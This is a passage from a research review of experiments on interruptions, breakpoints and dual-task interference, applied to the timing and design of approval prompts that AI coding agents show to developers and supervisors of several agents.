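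| Other fields on the form | 4.28 s | 9.9 |
| Words about cars | 4.43 s | 9.9 |

The lag was reliably shorter, by 0.4 seconds, with the name of the student's own field than with the car words. Names of other fields, which were similar to the work but no use as a reminder, did not produce a reliably different lag from either. The words also had no reliable effect on how often students resumed at the wrong field. The lag was 1.1 seconds longer for the hardest interruptions than for the easiest, a difference nearly three times the benefit of the reminder.

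In interviews afterwards, most students said they had used the name of their own field as an aid and ignored the other words. The "relevant" interruption thus worked as a reminder. Approval prompts seldom contain such a reminder, because an agent usually cannot tell which sentence or line the person was on. A prompt about the same file might happen to remind the person of the line, but nothing in these experiments suggests that people can count on it.

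### Similar material can get in the way

Some of the studies Fluegel reviews found that people resumed work more slowly after an interruption similar to their task. Pankok and colleagues (2017) interrupted people who were assembling Lego with either another Lego assembly or arithmetic, and people took longer to resume after the Lego interruption. But the instructions for the original assembly stayed on the screen, which may have affected how long they took. Iqbal and Bailey (2008) sent notifications to people doing computer tasks. People returned more slowly from notifications with content similar to their task than from general news, but found the news more frustrating. Latorella (1999) expected similar messages to do more harm in a simulated cockpit but found no difference.

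Iqbal and Bailey's result is consistent with the field study in that people may prefer related interruptions without returning from them any faster. That preference could matter for approval prompts, since annoyed users sometimes switch them off. But the evidence for the preference is also mixed, because neither Mark and colleagues nor Fluegel found that related interruptions caused noticeably less frustration.

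Piątkowski, Beaman and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting during interruptions*, examined similarity at the level of single steps. In one experiment, 60 people doing a Polish version of the seven-step UNRAVEL task were interrupted and had to perform one of its steps four times. This was the step they had just done, the step due next, or one from elsewhere in the sequence. They made more sequence errors after the interruption when the step came from elsewhere.

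Repeating a step remained the most common error after interruptions in which people had practised the last step, although the researchers had expected this practice to prevent the error by helping people remember the step. When people had practised the next step instead, they resumed about half a second faster, but their most common error was to skip that step. Performing a step seems to bring the following one to mind, whether or not the person has reached it. There were too few errors of each type for a statistical test, although a second experiment produced the same pattern.

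An approval prompt might cause the same mistake. Suppose the next item on a developer's checklist is to back up a database, and an agent working on another server asks for permission to back up its own. The developer approves, returns to the checklist thinking the backup is done, and deletes old records from a database that was never backed up. Nobody has tested this with real prompts, but a closely related prompt could be more dangerous than an unrelated one for this reason.

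In their other experiment, with 58 people, Piątkowski and colleagues included an unrelated interruption, in which people searched for a letter that played no part in the procedure. Error rates after it did not differ reliably from those after any of the related searches, so the researchers did not show that related interruptions are better than unrelated ones. They suggest that a step from the wrong part of the sequence may be especially confusing, in which case the other steps only looked helpful by comparison.

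Practice can offset some of the harm, but only under narrow conditions. In *The benefits of practice with interruptions is step-specific*, Zish, McCurry and Trafton (2020) had students fill in simulated medical orders and interrupted them with 15 seconds of subtraction. The last step was to close the patient's record. In the first experiment, students got this step wrong 31% of the time after an interruption and 1% without one. They improved with more interruptions at that step. In a second experiment, everyone had 18 interruptions, and those who had more of them at the last step still did better there, so the improvement came from practice at that step rather than general experience of being interrupted. Approval prompts vary in content and can arrive at any point in a person's work, so people have little chance to learn in this way.

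### The cost of getting into a prompt

People have to get back to their own work after an approval prompt, but they also have to understand what the agent is doing and why before they can judge the request.

Suppose an agent prompts a developer to approve "git push --force origin release", which overwrites the shared copy of a project's release version. The developer can look up what the command does in a few seconds. But to decide whether to allow it, they also need to remember what they asked for 25 minutes ago, find out what the agent has done since, and work out why it is trying to overwrite the release, none of which the command shows.

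The time people spend finding out what led to a command counts towards the interruption length, not the resumption lag. They can also approve the command without finding out.

Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about getting into an interrupting task, because the tasks they use, such as sums, need no background. Even so, people start more slowly on an unrelated task. In the experiment where people performed steps from the procedure, Piątkowski and colleagues found that the first repetition took about a second longer when the step was neither the one they had just done nor the next one, but the difference then disappeared. In the letter-search experiment, people also completed slightly fewer searches in eight seconds when the letter came from outside the procedure, which the researchers attributed to a delay in preparing for the task.

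Switching between simple operations that people have just practised takes a second. Reading an agent's recent history takes much longer. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with about 5 for an adult reader. At 34 tokens per second, one minute of output takes more than six minutes to read, so the person has to choose what to look at or rely on a summary.

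Getting in can also make it harder to get back, because reconstructing what an agent did occupies working memory.

How much a person pays at each end depends on their situation:

- **Watching the agent.** The person has followed the steps that led to the prompt, so they pay little at either end.
- **Doing other work.** A prompt about a file the person is editing spares them the effort of learning what the file is for. They still have to find out why the agent wants to change it, and they may mix up its version with their own. If the prompt concerns a different job, they have to switch subject in both directions.
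- **Supervising several agents.** A prompt from one agent is usually unrelated to whatever the person is checking for another. They have to set aside one agent's history to recall a second, then recover the first.

The risk particular to the middle case is that someone who knows a file well may feel ready to judge a change to it at once, without knowing the agent's reason for making it. Whether familiarity leads people to approve bad changes more often is an open question, which none of the experiments in this section tested.

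### Assistants that interrupt with suggestions

Most direct studies of AI systems that interrupt people have measured suggestions rather than approval prompts, such as when a programming assistant detects something in a person's code and offers help without being asked. These suggestions nearly always concern the current work, so the studies show how people respond to interruptions that should be easy to switch to.

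Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers use three versions of a coding assistant for up to 30 minutes each. The first responded only to the programmer's prompts and comments in the code. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative, such as after the programmer finished a block of code or ran the program. The third did the same and also showed a cursor where it was working and attached conversations to particular lines.

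| Version of the assistant | Average time to take in a response | Disruption (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Responds when prompted | 34.5 s | 1.56 |
| Also acts unprompted | 19.8 s | 4.61 |
| Acts unprompted, with cursor and attached conversations | 18.7 s | 3.78 |

People understood the unprompted help about 15 seconds faster, but felt more disrupted by it. Average task completion time did not differ reliably between versions.

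Programmers may have read faster because the help better matched the code at hand, as Pu and colleagues suggest. Shorter messages may also explain some of the difference. When programmers finished a block of code, the assistant often just acknowledged this and asked whether they needed anything else, and they ignored about half of those messages.

Programmers blamed much of the disruption on not knowing what the assistant was doing. One said the collaboration became chaotic because they could not see which part of the code the assistant had changed. The assistant's visible cursor helped some people follow its work, but the drop in the disruption rating from 4.61 to 3.78 was not statistically reliable. Of 398 unprompted interventions, programmers took up 53% and ignored or missed 35%. The remaining 12% drew them away from their work for something they then dismissed or undid.

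Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, took a similar assistant out of the laboratory. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal code editor for five working days. It offered to improve their code on three occasions:

| Occasion | Offers | Developers engaged | Developers dismissed the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
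| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
| After the developer committed (saved a finished set of) changes | 155 | 52% | not given |

All of these offers concerned code the developer had just been working on, but developers still turned many of them down. One developer compared the offers after a rejected edit to advertising. Since every offer was related to the developer's work, relatedness cannot explain the differences between the rows. The offers differed in timing, which the next section covers, and in content, because only those made after a commit were for a review of finished work.

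Kuo and colleagues also timed how long developers took to accept or copy a piece of suggested code. Developers took 45 seconds on average when the assistant had started the conversation and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. The researchers see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. But 42% of the suggestions in developer-started conversations were example code that developers had to adapt, compared with 15% in assistant-started ones, where most were ready to apply. The averages also leave out suggestions that developers read and rejected, because the study timed only code that they used.

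Kuo and colleagues did not collect the code for privacy reasons, so they could not tell whether the suggestions developers accepted were good. In their survey, two-thirds of developers said they easily understood how the suggestions related to their task, but only 27% considered the suggestions reliable. Evidently, it is much easier to see how a change relates to the task than to know whether it is right.

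Suggestions and approvals also differ in what happens when people ignore them. A developer who ignores a suggestion loses a possible improvement and carries on, but if they ignore an approval prompt, the agent may sit idle until they come back. The share of people who engage with suggestions is therefore weak evidence of how many would read an approval prompt carefully. Neither study measured a catch rate.

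### Supervising several agents

Getting into the work behind a prompt probably takes the most effort for people who run several agents, and this way of working is spreading. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who usually opens three or four coding sessions at once and checks in when needed. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, also reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, because an automated reviewer handles most permissions. With fewer prompts, people return to a session less often, but each prompt may follow a longer stretch of work they have not seen and so could take more effort to get into.

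Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work. One person could not remember or even find what they had told the agent in one window after concentrating on another. Seven kept written logs of decisions and results, partly to help them resume the work later.

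Developers also failed to notice when an agent needed them. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which called for an immediate response. Some returned to a session to find that it had been waiting for an answer all along.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps summaries of what each agent has done, and shows a dashboard on which an agent's card blinks when the agent needs attention. Sixteen Microsoft employees, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it. They had 20 minutes for six programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six comparable tasks without it.

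| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that their interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

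The last five rows are average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. With the tool, people rated themselves much better at noticing when an agent needed them and found switching less disruptive. Their sense of what each agent was working on improved less, and that result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Feelings of control and of successful intervention did not change reliably, but with 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in either.

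These results fit the distinction between noticing a prompt and understanding its context. A blinking card keeps requests from going unanswered, but it does less to explain what the agent has been doing. The summaries were meant to explain that, yet participants rated them the least useful part of the tool (5.1 out of 7, compared with 6.9 for the dashboard). Participants may not have forgotten much in twenty minutes, so summaries could prove more useful over a working day.

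The experiment does not show whether people supervised the agents more safely, because it did not require them to review or merge code and did not measure how many harmful actions they let through. People with the tool also ran about one more agent at a time, which gave them more work to keep track of. Long and colleagues recommend that future tools combine an overview of progress with a quick way back to the code and other evidence developers need to judge what an agent has done.

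## How the moment of a prompt affects the interrupted work

In a study by Kuo and colleagues, developers were more receptive to offers of help after committing changes than after rejecting an AI edit. A commit completes a piece of work, but a developer who has just rejected an edit still has a problem to solve. Controlled experiments can measure the effect of timing by sending the same kind of interruption at different moments.

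### Why mental load falls at a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a moment between two units of work, such as after finishing a paragraph or a test run. Within a unit, people have to remember details that they will not need afterwards. A developer copying a port number from one configuration file to another has to remember the number and where it goes until they have typed it, but can forget both once they have saved the file. Bailey and Konstan (2006) describe a boundary between tasks as a period when a person has released the mental resources for one task and not yet allocated them to the next. A person who receives a prompt then has few details to lose track of.

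Bailey and Konstan interrupted people with headlines to read or market problems to reason about, either during short tasks such as adding and counting or between them. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) reports that, compared with interruptions between tasks, those during tasks made people take up to 27% longer, make up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious.

Small units of work sit inside larger ones. Psychologists established this by asking people to watch videos of everyday activities, such as washing dishes, and mark where one unit ended and the next began. Viewers largely agreed on the boundaries of both the largest and the smallest meaningful units, and a large unit tended to end where a small one did. For computer work, Iqbal and Bailey distinguish three sizes:

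| Breakpoint | Example from programming | Median time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Switching from editing code to compiling it | 114 s |
| Medium | Switching from one source file to another in the same project | 158 s |
| Coarse | Leaving the programming task for a media player | 190 s |

The times come from recordings of people programming, editing documents and manipulating images. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, interruptions disrupted people less at coarser breakpoints. Waiting for a coarse breakpoint therefore makes an interruption less disruptive, but the wait is usually longer. Looking for breakpoints smaller than the fine ones seems pointless, since no experiment had shown that waiting for one was better than interrupting immediately.

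### What a well-timed interruption saves

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), asked 25 people to watch recordings of three computer tasks and write down the breakpoints between units of work. They predicted that the best moment to interrupt would be between two units that most viewers had identified, and the worst would be in the middle of a unit that few had. Sixteen students then did the tasks: correcting a document, summarising a short film and finding a publication on the web. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and, at the chosen moment, sent a full-screen news story that the student had to title. Each student did each kind of task four times, once without interruption and once each with an interruption at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment and a random moment.

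Students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher after interruptions at the worst moments than at the best. They also rated the interrupting program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Ratings for random moments mostly fell in between, but only felt time pressure was reliably lower at the best moments than at random ones. Random moments are the fairer comparison for approval prompts, because an agent that doesn't account for what the person is doing will rarely interrupt at the worst moment every time.

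One of the worst moments was unusually bad because the news story covered the film while it was playing, and many students turned the sound down until they had answered. Timing had no reliable effect on total task time or resumption lag, but the program logged events only to the second and could have missed a small difference.

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) did find a large difference in resumption lag. Iqbal and Bailey had first used an eye tracker to record people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, and matched the readings to the steps of three tasks. Twelve people then planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails, and were interrupted at the boundary between steps where mental load was lowest, at the one where it was highest, or at random. In the editing task, for example, the load was lowest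 after the last edit and before saving, and highest between placing the cursor and typing a change.

| | Low-load boundary | High-load boundary | Random moment | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average resumption lag | 2.06 s | 6.69 s | 5.66 s | |
| Annoyance (higher is worse) | 1.69 | 2.07 | 2.35 | 1.26 |
| Respect for the person's work (higher is better) | 3.02 | 1.85 | 2.17 | 4.02 |

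People resumed work about three times faster after interruptions at low-load boundaries than at high-load moments, although the two were on average only a few seconds apart. The differences in annoyance were borderline. The high-load moments were also boundaries between steps, so a boundary is a good moment to interrupt only if the person has nothing left to hold in mind.

The lags probably overstate what good timing saves, because they include the time the next step would have taken anyway, and opening a save menu may be quicker than making an edit. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, the whole delay was only about half a second.

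### Software that holds notifications

In both of these experiments, a person watched the screen and chose the moment. An agent would need software to do this, and Iqbal and Bailey built Oasis to test whether software could. It works as follows:

1. An application with something to show sends Oasis a request. The request states which kind of breakpoint to wait for and the longest acceptable wait, for example the next medium breakpoint within 300 seconds.
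2. Oasis keeps a 30-second record of the user's actions, such as switching windows, finishing a line of code or compiling a program. Every few seconds, statistical models estimate from this record whether the user has just reached a breakpoint.
3. When a suitable breakpoint occurs, or the time runs out, Oasis signals the application to show its notification.

Oasis detected breakpoints poorly at first. Six people used it during their own programming or diagram work, then watched recordings of the work and marked their breakpoints. Iqbal and Bailey report that the locations Oasis detected matched those the users marked for 43% of breakpoints in programming and 40% in diagram editing. Oasis was even worse at distinguishing between kinds of breakpoints.

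The researchers therefore retrained the models to find breakpoints of any kind, and the models then found 59% of those in programming and 52% of those in diagram editing. Sixteen students tested this version during open-ended tasks that took about two hours. Each received 16 notifications, which Oasis either showed immediately or held until the next breakpoint it detected. Holding notifications reduced frustration by 20%, and students turned to a held notification 25% sooner after it appeared than to an immediate one. Oasis held notifications for about 90 seconds on average, so students still read them later than they would have without it.

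In interviews, students said they wanted notifications relevant to their task while they were still working on it, and all others after they had left it. By that standard, a prompt from an agent working on the same code should wait for a fine or medium breakpoint, and a prompt from an unrelated job should wait for a coarse one. This suits the person receiving the prompts, but the unrelated agent has to wait longest for an answer.

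### A boundary can hide an unfinished step

Some tasks feel finished before they are. For example, a developer might give themselves temporary administrator access to a database, run an update and see a message that it succeeded. Software that detects breakpoints in work could easily treat that message as an ideal moment for a prompt, even though the developer still has to remove the access.

Li, Blandford and colleagues studied this kind of omission in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (2008), using a simulated doughnut machine. Participants set five compartments in a fixed order, started the machine, dismissed a report on the finished doughnuts, and then had to clean the machine before fetching the next order from another computer. On some trials, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted them. In the first experiment, with data from 31 people,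 participants had to clean the machine after every order. In the second, with 34 people, they had to clean it after a third of the orders, and a message at the start told them when.

| When the interruption came | Forgot to clean, first experiment | Forgot to clean, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Just before cleaning | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Earlier in the task | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| No interruption | 8.6% | 23.5% |

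In the first experiment, interruptions just before the final step, cleaning the machine, more than tripled the rate at which participants forgot it. Earlier interruptions made no reliable difference in either experiment. Li and colleagues explain this with the memory-for-goals model, in which each step of a practised procedure brings the next one to mind. After an earlier interruption, participants still had to dismiss the report, which reminded them to clean. When the interruption came between dismissing the report and cleaning, they returned to a machine that looked ready for a new order and a signal to fetch one.

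Interruptions earlier in the task also led to errors, even though they came at what look like good breakpoints. These interruptions all came just after participants had finished with a compartment, before they went on to the next one or started the machine. In the first experiment, participants made a sequence error at the next step 22.6% of the time after an interruption, compared with 0.6% without one. The machine cleared each compartment's settings once they were complete, so nothing on the screen showed participants their progress.

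Interrupting people at a breakpoint, when their mental load is low, annoys them less and probably helps them recover faster, but they can still lose their place in a procedure. For a developer working through a checklist, the safest moment for a prompt is after the last clean-up step. If the prompt can't wait, a visible list with completed steps ticked off should help, although Li and colleagues did not test one. The interruption they studied was also longer than most approvals, and more like a prompt that requires someone to read an agent's log.

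### The value of a short warning

People who cannot choose when an interruption comes may still be able to prepare for it. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, studied what people do during the interruption lag. Participants played a game in which they supplied tanks with fuel and ammunition, and a warning came 8 seconds before each interruption. When participants thought aloud, they spent some of this time reviewing where they were, but most of it on what they would do when they came back. The warning shortened their resumption lag by about 3 seconds.

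In *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004), 96 students played the same game and had a warning of 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before each interruption. During the warning, half of them could still see the game, and the others saw a blank screen. The interruption was 30 to 45 seconds of classifying objects on a radar display. Students took 3.8 seconds to resume the game, twice the usual gap between their actions. Those who could see the game during the warning resumed reliably faster than the others only when the warning lasted 8 seconds.

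Students who could see the game did not resume faster as warnings got longer, so the results do not quite fit the idea that people need 8 seconds to prepare. The gap opened because students looking at a blank screen resumed more slowly. Altmann and Trafton suggest that boredom may have let these students' minds wander.

Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), found a benefit from much shorter pauses, again using the disk puzzle and the mood questionnaire. In one experiment with 24 students, the questionnaire covered the screen immediately, covered it after a 2-second freeze, or appeared in a corner and left the puzzle visible.

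| Interruption | Time to make the next move |
|---|---|
| None | 3.50 s |
| In a corner of the screen | 4.91 s |
| Full screen, after a 2-second pause | 4.81 s |
| Full screen, at once | 6.65 s |

The pause helped as much as keeping the puzzle in view throughout, which suggests that the moments before people turn away matter most. People can use those moments to link their next move to something on the screen, such as the red disk on the left peg.

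Such a link helps only if the cue is still there when people return. In further experiments, Hodgetts and Jones swapped the colours of the disks during the interruption without changing the solution, and people took about 0.9 seconds longer to resume. Changing the colour of the pegs, which did not matter to the solution, had no effect. In another experiment with 40 students, a 3-second pause helped them resume faster when the disks looked the same as before, but not when the disk colours had changed.

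This finding matters especially for agents, because an agent can change the screen while the person is answering its prompt. Suppose a developer leaves a half-written function to approve an edit to the same file, and the agent then inserts forty lines above the function. The text the developer was using as a cue scrolls out of view. Nobody has tested this with a real agent, but keeping the file's visible lines in place until the developer resumes would be an easy precaution.

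A forced pause saves no time overall. The 2-second freeze made people about 2 seconds faster at resuming their task, and the 8-second warning in the tank game made them only 3 seconds faster. But people in these experiments could do nothing else while they waited. A small notice that leaves the keyboard free lets a developer use the warning time to finish a sentence before turning to the prompt.

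In an experiment by Dodhia and Dismukes (2003), people were more likely to remember to return to an interrupted task if they had a 10-second pause between the interruption and the next task. An agent that sends one prompt immediately after another removes this pause.

### Who chooses the moment

McFarlane (1998) foresaw the problem with agents. Delegating a task to one means supervising it, and whenever the agent has to start an exchange, it interrupts a person who is busy with something else. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, compared four ways of deciding when that should happen. Applied to an approval prompt, they are:

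- **Immediate.** The prompt takes over the screen, and the person has to answer before continuing.
- **Negotiated.** A notice appears, and the person chooses when to turn to it.
- **Mediated.** Software such as Oasis chooses a moment on the person's behalf.
- **Scheduled.** Prompts appear at times set in advance, for example every 15 minutes.

None of the four was best on every measure. People performed well when they could negotiate, but they did not always deal with the interrupting task promptly. Many approval prompts are negotiated in practice, because they wait in the agent's own window until the person looks. Some of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed left agents waiting this way.

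People vary in how well they use the option to postpone an interruption. *Interruptions, visual cues, and the microstructure of interaction* (Weng, Huber and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which the task alternated between high and low mental load, and people waited for low load before switching to the interruption in 94% of cases. In the disk puzzle, people who could postpone the interruption took it at once about half the time, and having the choice did not help them resume faster (Hodgetts and Jones, 2007, *Reminders, Alerts and Pop-ups*). Intensive care nurses in an observational study finished what they were doing before turning to the interruption in about 19% of cases.

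A design that encouraged people to finish a step before responding to an interruption would be useful, but Weng and colleagues did not find one. An earlier simulation had suggested that nurses were more likely to make a colleague wait if a screen showed the next steps of the task the nurses were doing. Weng and colleagues recreated the situation with pages of linked equations and an animated character that kept asking participants to play noughts and crosses. Showing the remaining equations seemed to make people postpone the game more often, but the effect disappeared in a second experiment that removed a flaw in the design. Repeating both experiments in another country produced the same results.

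### What changes when an agent is waiting

Delaying a message about new software by 90 seconds hardly affects its reader, but an approval prompt usually blocks the agent, so the same delay stops the agent's work for 90 seconds.

Suppose a developer is in the middle of a paragraph when an agent asks to install a software package. The developer needs 20 seconds to answer, and the agent then needs another 12 minutes to finish. The paragraph will end in a minute and a half, about as long as Oasis held its notifications. If the resumption lags match those at the high-load and low-load boundaries in the 2005 experiment, the two choices compare as follows:

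| | Prompt appears at once | Prompt waits for the breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is idle | 0.33 min | 1.83 min |
| Developer spends answering and resuming | 0.44 min | 0.37 min |
| Agent finishes after | 12.33 min | 13.83 min |

Waiting saves the developer 4.6 seconds and delays the agent by 90. If the agent asks six times in the same way, the developer saves less than half a minute in total and the result arrives nine minutes later. On time alone, holding a prompt is worthwhile if

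s > c × w

where s is the developer's time saved, w is the extra time the agent waits, and c is the cost of a second of agent idleness, measured in seconds of the developer's time. Here c would have to be below about 0.05, which means that a minute of idleness must cost the developer less than about three seconds.

An approval prompt can often wait. If the developer plans to write for another half hour before looking at the agent's result, a delay of a minute and a half doesn't matter. But if they need the result for a meeting in 13 minutes, holding the prompt means they won't have it in time. An agent with other work that doesn't depend on the approval may not need to stop while its request waits in a queue.

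The calculation also leaves out several benefits of waiting. The developer will probably be less annoyed and less tempted to switch prompts off. They may also make a worse decision when a prompt arrives in the middle of a paragraph, because of dual-task interference, the loss of performance when two tasks compete for the same mental resources. A well-timed prompt could even save minutes if a badly timed one makes the developer more likely to start checking email, but none of these experiments measured that.

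A short limit on the wait avoids much of the conflict. In the 2005 experiment, the low-load moments were only a few seconds from the others. If a breakpoint comes within five seconds, the developer saves almost as much time as the agent loses. A limit of ten or fifteen seconds would be long enough to reach the end of many sentences and some test runs, but not of longer stretches of concentration, and would delay the agent only briefly. When the limit expires, the software should show the prompt and keep the action blocked, because letting it proceed without an answer would treat silence as approval.

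The best timing also depends on what the person is doing. Someone watching the agent has no other work to interrupt, so the prompt should appear at once. Someone supervising several agents may be reading one prompt when another arrives. The natural breakpoint is when they answer the first, so the second should wait until then, plus a few seconds for them to see what the first agent does next. This briefly delays one agent but keeps its request from interrupting a safety check.

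## How the moment of a prompt affects the decision

In the last section's example, holding a prompt until the end of a paragraph saved the developer 4.6 seconds and delayed the agent by 90 seconds. That comparison ignored the possibility that the developer would answer better at one moment than the other. Students in Hodgetts and Jones's study took longer to do sums when interrupted halfway through a puzzle than between puzzles, and judging an agent's request often takes more thought than a sum. If people judge requests less well when they are busy, timing affects the catch rate as well as the interrupted work.

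### Why two tasks interfere

Two tasks done at once can interfere with each other even when both are trivial. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, pressing a button in response to a signal can delay a second response by half a second or more. A half-second delay would add about 7 metres to a driver's braking distance at 30 mph.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why tasks interfere with each other. Suppose a developer is keeping the port number 8443 in mind when an agent asks to delete a folder. On the shared-capacity account, the developer can think about both at once, but they share a limited supply of attention, so each gets less than it needs. On the bottleneck account, some mental operations, such as choosing a response, can serve only one task at a time. The developer then has to either stop thinking about the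 port number to consider the folder properly, or keep it in mind and answer with little thought.

*Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* (Hirsch, Koch and Bock, 2026) also describes a strategic bottleneck, in which people could make both choices at once but make them in turn to avoid mixing up the tasks. Brain-imaging studies have found support for both main accounts. Both predict that the developer will judge the request better after typing the port number.

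Even then, a prompt should still hurt performance somewhat, because the developer has to switch tasks. Hirsch and colleagues had 44 people sort digits (odd or even) and letters (vowel or consonant) in quick succession. People did worse on the second item when it called for a different task from the first. The drop in performance was about the same whether or not they had finished the first item when the second appeared.

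### Permission warnings answered with a code in mind

Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, measured how an unfinished task affects a security decision. Their 24 participants lay in a brain scanner and answered warnings like those the Chrome browser shows before it installs an extension (a small add-on program). Each warning listed the permissions the extension requested. Participants had learned beforehand which permissions were malicious, and had repeated a quiz until they classified every one correctly. They had to reject any warning that included a malicious permission and accept the rest.

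In the interrupted condition, each round went as follows:

1. A seven-digit code appeared for five seconds.
2. The code vanished and a warning appeared. Participants had about seven seconds to accept or reject it.
3. Participants picked the code out from among several others.

In another condition, participants picked out the code before the warning appeared. In the last condition, they only answered warnings. Each participant did 18 rounds per condition, which gave 432 answers for each.

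| When the warning appeared | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| While holding the code in memory | 99 | 22.9% |
| After picking out the code | 38 | 8.8% |
| With no other task | 32 | 7.4% |

People made more than two and a half times as many mistakes while holding the code in memory as they did just after using it. They had all passed the quiz on the rules, so the extra mistakes came from failing to apply them. After using the code, they did about as well as can be expected on this task, since the difference between 8.8% and 7.4% could be due to chance.

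The result is less certain than the published statistics imply. Jenkins and colleagues' test treats the 432 answers as independent, but they came from only 24 people, and a few careless participants could account for many of the mistakes. The error rate also combines malicious permissions that people accepted with harmless ones that they rejected, so it measures overall accuracy rather than how often people rejected malicious permissions.

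### What the brain scans add

The scans showed that the medial temporal lobe, a region people use to recall facts and events, was less active when participants answered warnings while remembering a code than when they had no other task. Participants whose activity fell further also tended to have a larger increase in mistakes, and the fall accounted for about 27% of the variation in that increase. This suggests that people remembering the code had trouble recalling the rules they had learned, and were not simply clicking in a hurry.

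However, this is only a correlation among 24 people, and the scans are weaker evidence about timing than the error rates. Jenkins and colleagues compared the interrupted condition with the later-warning condition using the periods when participants were holding the code in memory. Activity was lower if a warning appeared during that period, which may mean only that the warning disrupted their memory of the code. In a supplementary analysis that bears more directly on the decision, activity during the later warnings was similar to activity during warnings with no other task.

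Both the shared-capacity and the bottleneck account predict these drops in activity, so the scans do not favour either. They do suggest that decisions that depend on memory are at risk when a person is busy. An approval often depends on remembered facts, such as what the developer asked for half an hour ago or which folder holds the only copy of some data. A busy person who struggles to recall them may approve a command that they would have recognised as wrong a minute later.

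### Whether people respond to a message at all

Jenkins and colleagues then tested timing outside the laboratory. They recruited 856 people online and paid each a dollar for about six minutes' work. Participants thought they were helping to build a video archive. They watched a 30-second commercial, summarised it on a second website, waited ten seconds while the site "processed" the video, and copied a confirmation code to another page to get paid.

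Each participant saw a message from the Chrome Cleanup Tool at one of nine moments, which the researchers chose with Google engineers. The message offered to remove unwanted software and restore the browser's settings. It stayed on the page until the participant answered it, dismissed it or closed the page.

| When the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
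| While waiting for the video to process | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On switching to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

Participants ignored the Chrome message less often at each of the five quieter moments than at any of the four busy ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how long it had been on the screen. BYU's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016) reports that Chrome's developers then added better timing for the message to their planned changes.

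Among the quieter moments, participants were about 20 percentage points less likely to ignore the message while waiting for something than when between two activities. Someone waiting for a page to load can read the message without delaying anything, unlike someone between activities, who could start the next one at once. Developers often wait for a program to compile or a test run to finish, and a prompt that arrives then uses time they would have lost anyway.

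When a message appeared as people were moving the mouse to close a page, 74% ignored it. They had already decided what to do next and were doing it. Software might treat this movement as the end of a task, but a program that looks for good moments to interrupt would have to wait until the person has completed it.

Participants also seldom came back to a badly timed message. When a message appeared ten seconds into the video, 79% never responded, even though it was still there when the video ended. Designs that show a notice immediately and leave it up until the person turns to it may have the same problem. The person may notice it while busy, put it out of mind and not think of it again when they are free.

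### What mouse movements reveal

A click doesn't show that someone read the message, so Jenkins and colleagues also tracked mouse movements. People tend to move more slowly and less directly to the button when they are reading and deciding than when they dismiss a message unread. Participants who responded at the quieter moments moved more slowly and strayed further from a straight path, which suggests that they gave the message more thought.

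This evidence covers only the 380 people who responded. Just 77 of them saw the message at one of the busy moments, and they may have differed from the many who ignored it. Slow, wandering movement is also an indirect sign of thought, since a distracted person might move the same way.

*Not Now* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2015) proposed mouse movements as a general measure of dual-task interference, along with motion and location data on phones. The software that displays an agent's prompts could similarly record how people move the mouse to the Yes button. If they move fast and straight to it far more often when they are typing than when they are waiting, the prompts are probably arriving at bad times, though one such movement in answer to a familiar command would not prove carelessness.

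### From permission warnings to agents' prompts

The scanner experiment closely resembles an approval decision. People read a short request while keeping something else in mind, then accept or reject it, and some requests are harmful. The main differences affect how large the effect would be with an agent:

- The code vanished from the screen, so participants had to keep rehearsing it. A developer's half-written line usually stays visible, which leaves more attention for the prompt.
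- Participants had only seconds to answer. An agent that waits lets the developer finish typing the port number first, although a prompt that covers the screen takes that option away.
- Participants applied a memorised list. A developer has to work out what a command does and whether it fits their request, which probably suffers more from divided attention than looking up a rule.

The Chrome experiment is less directly relevant because it measured how many people engaged with a message, not how many made the right choice. It counted pressing "Dismiss" as a response, since people in a pilot had reasonably suspected that the message was itself malware and dismissed it.

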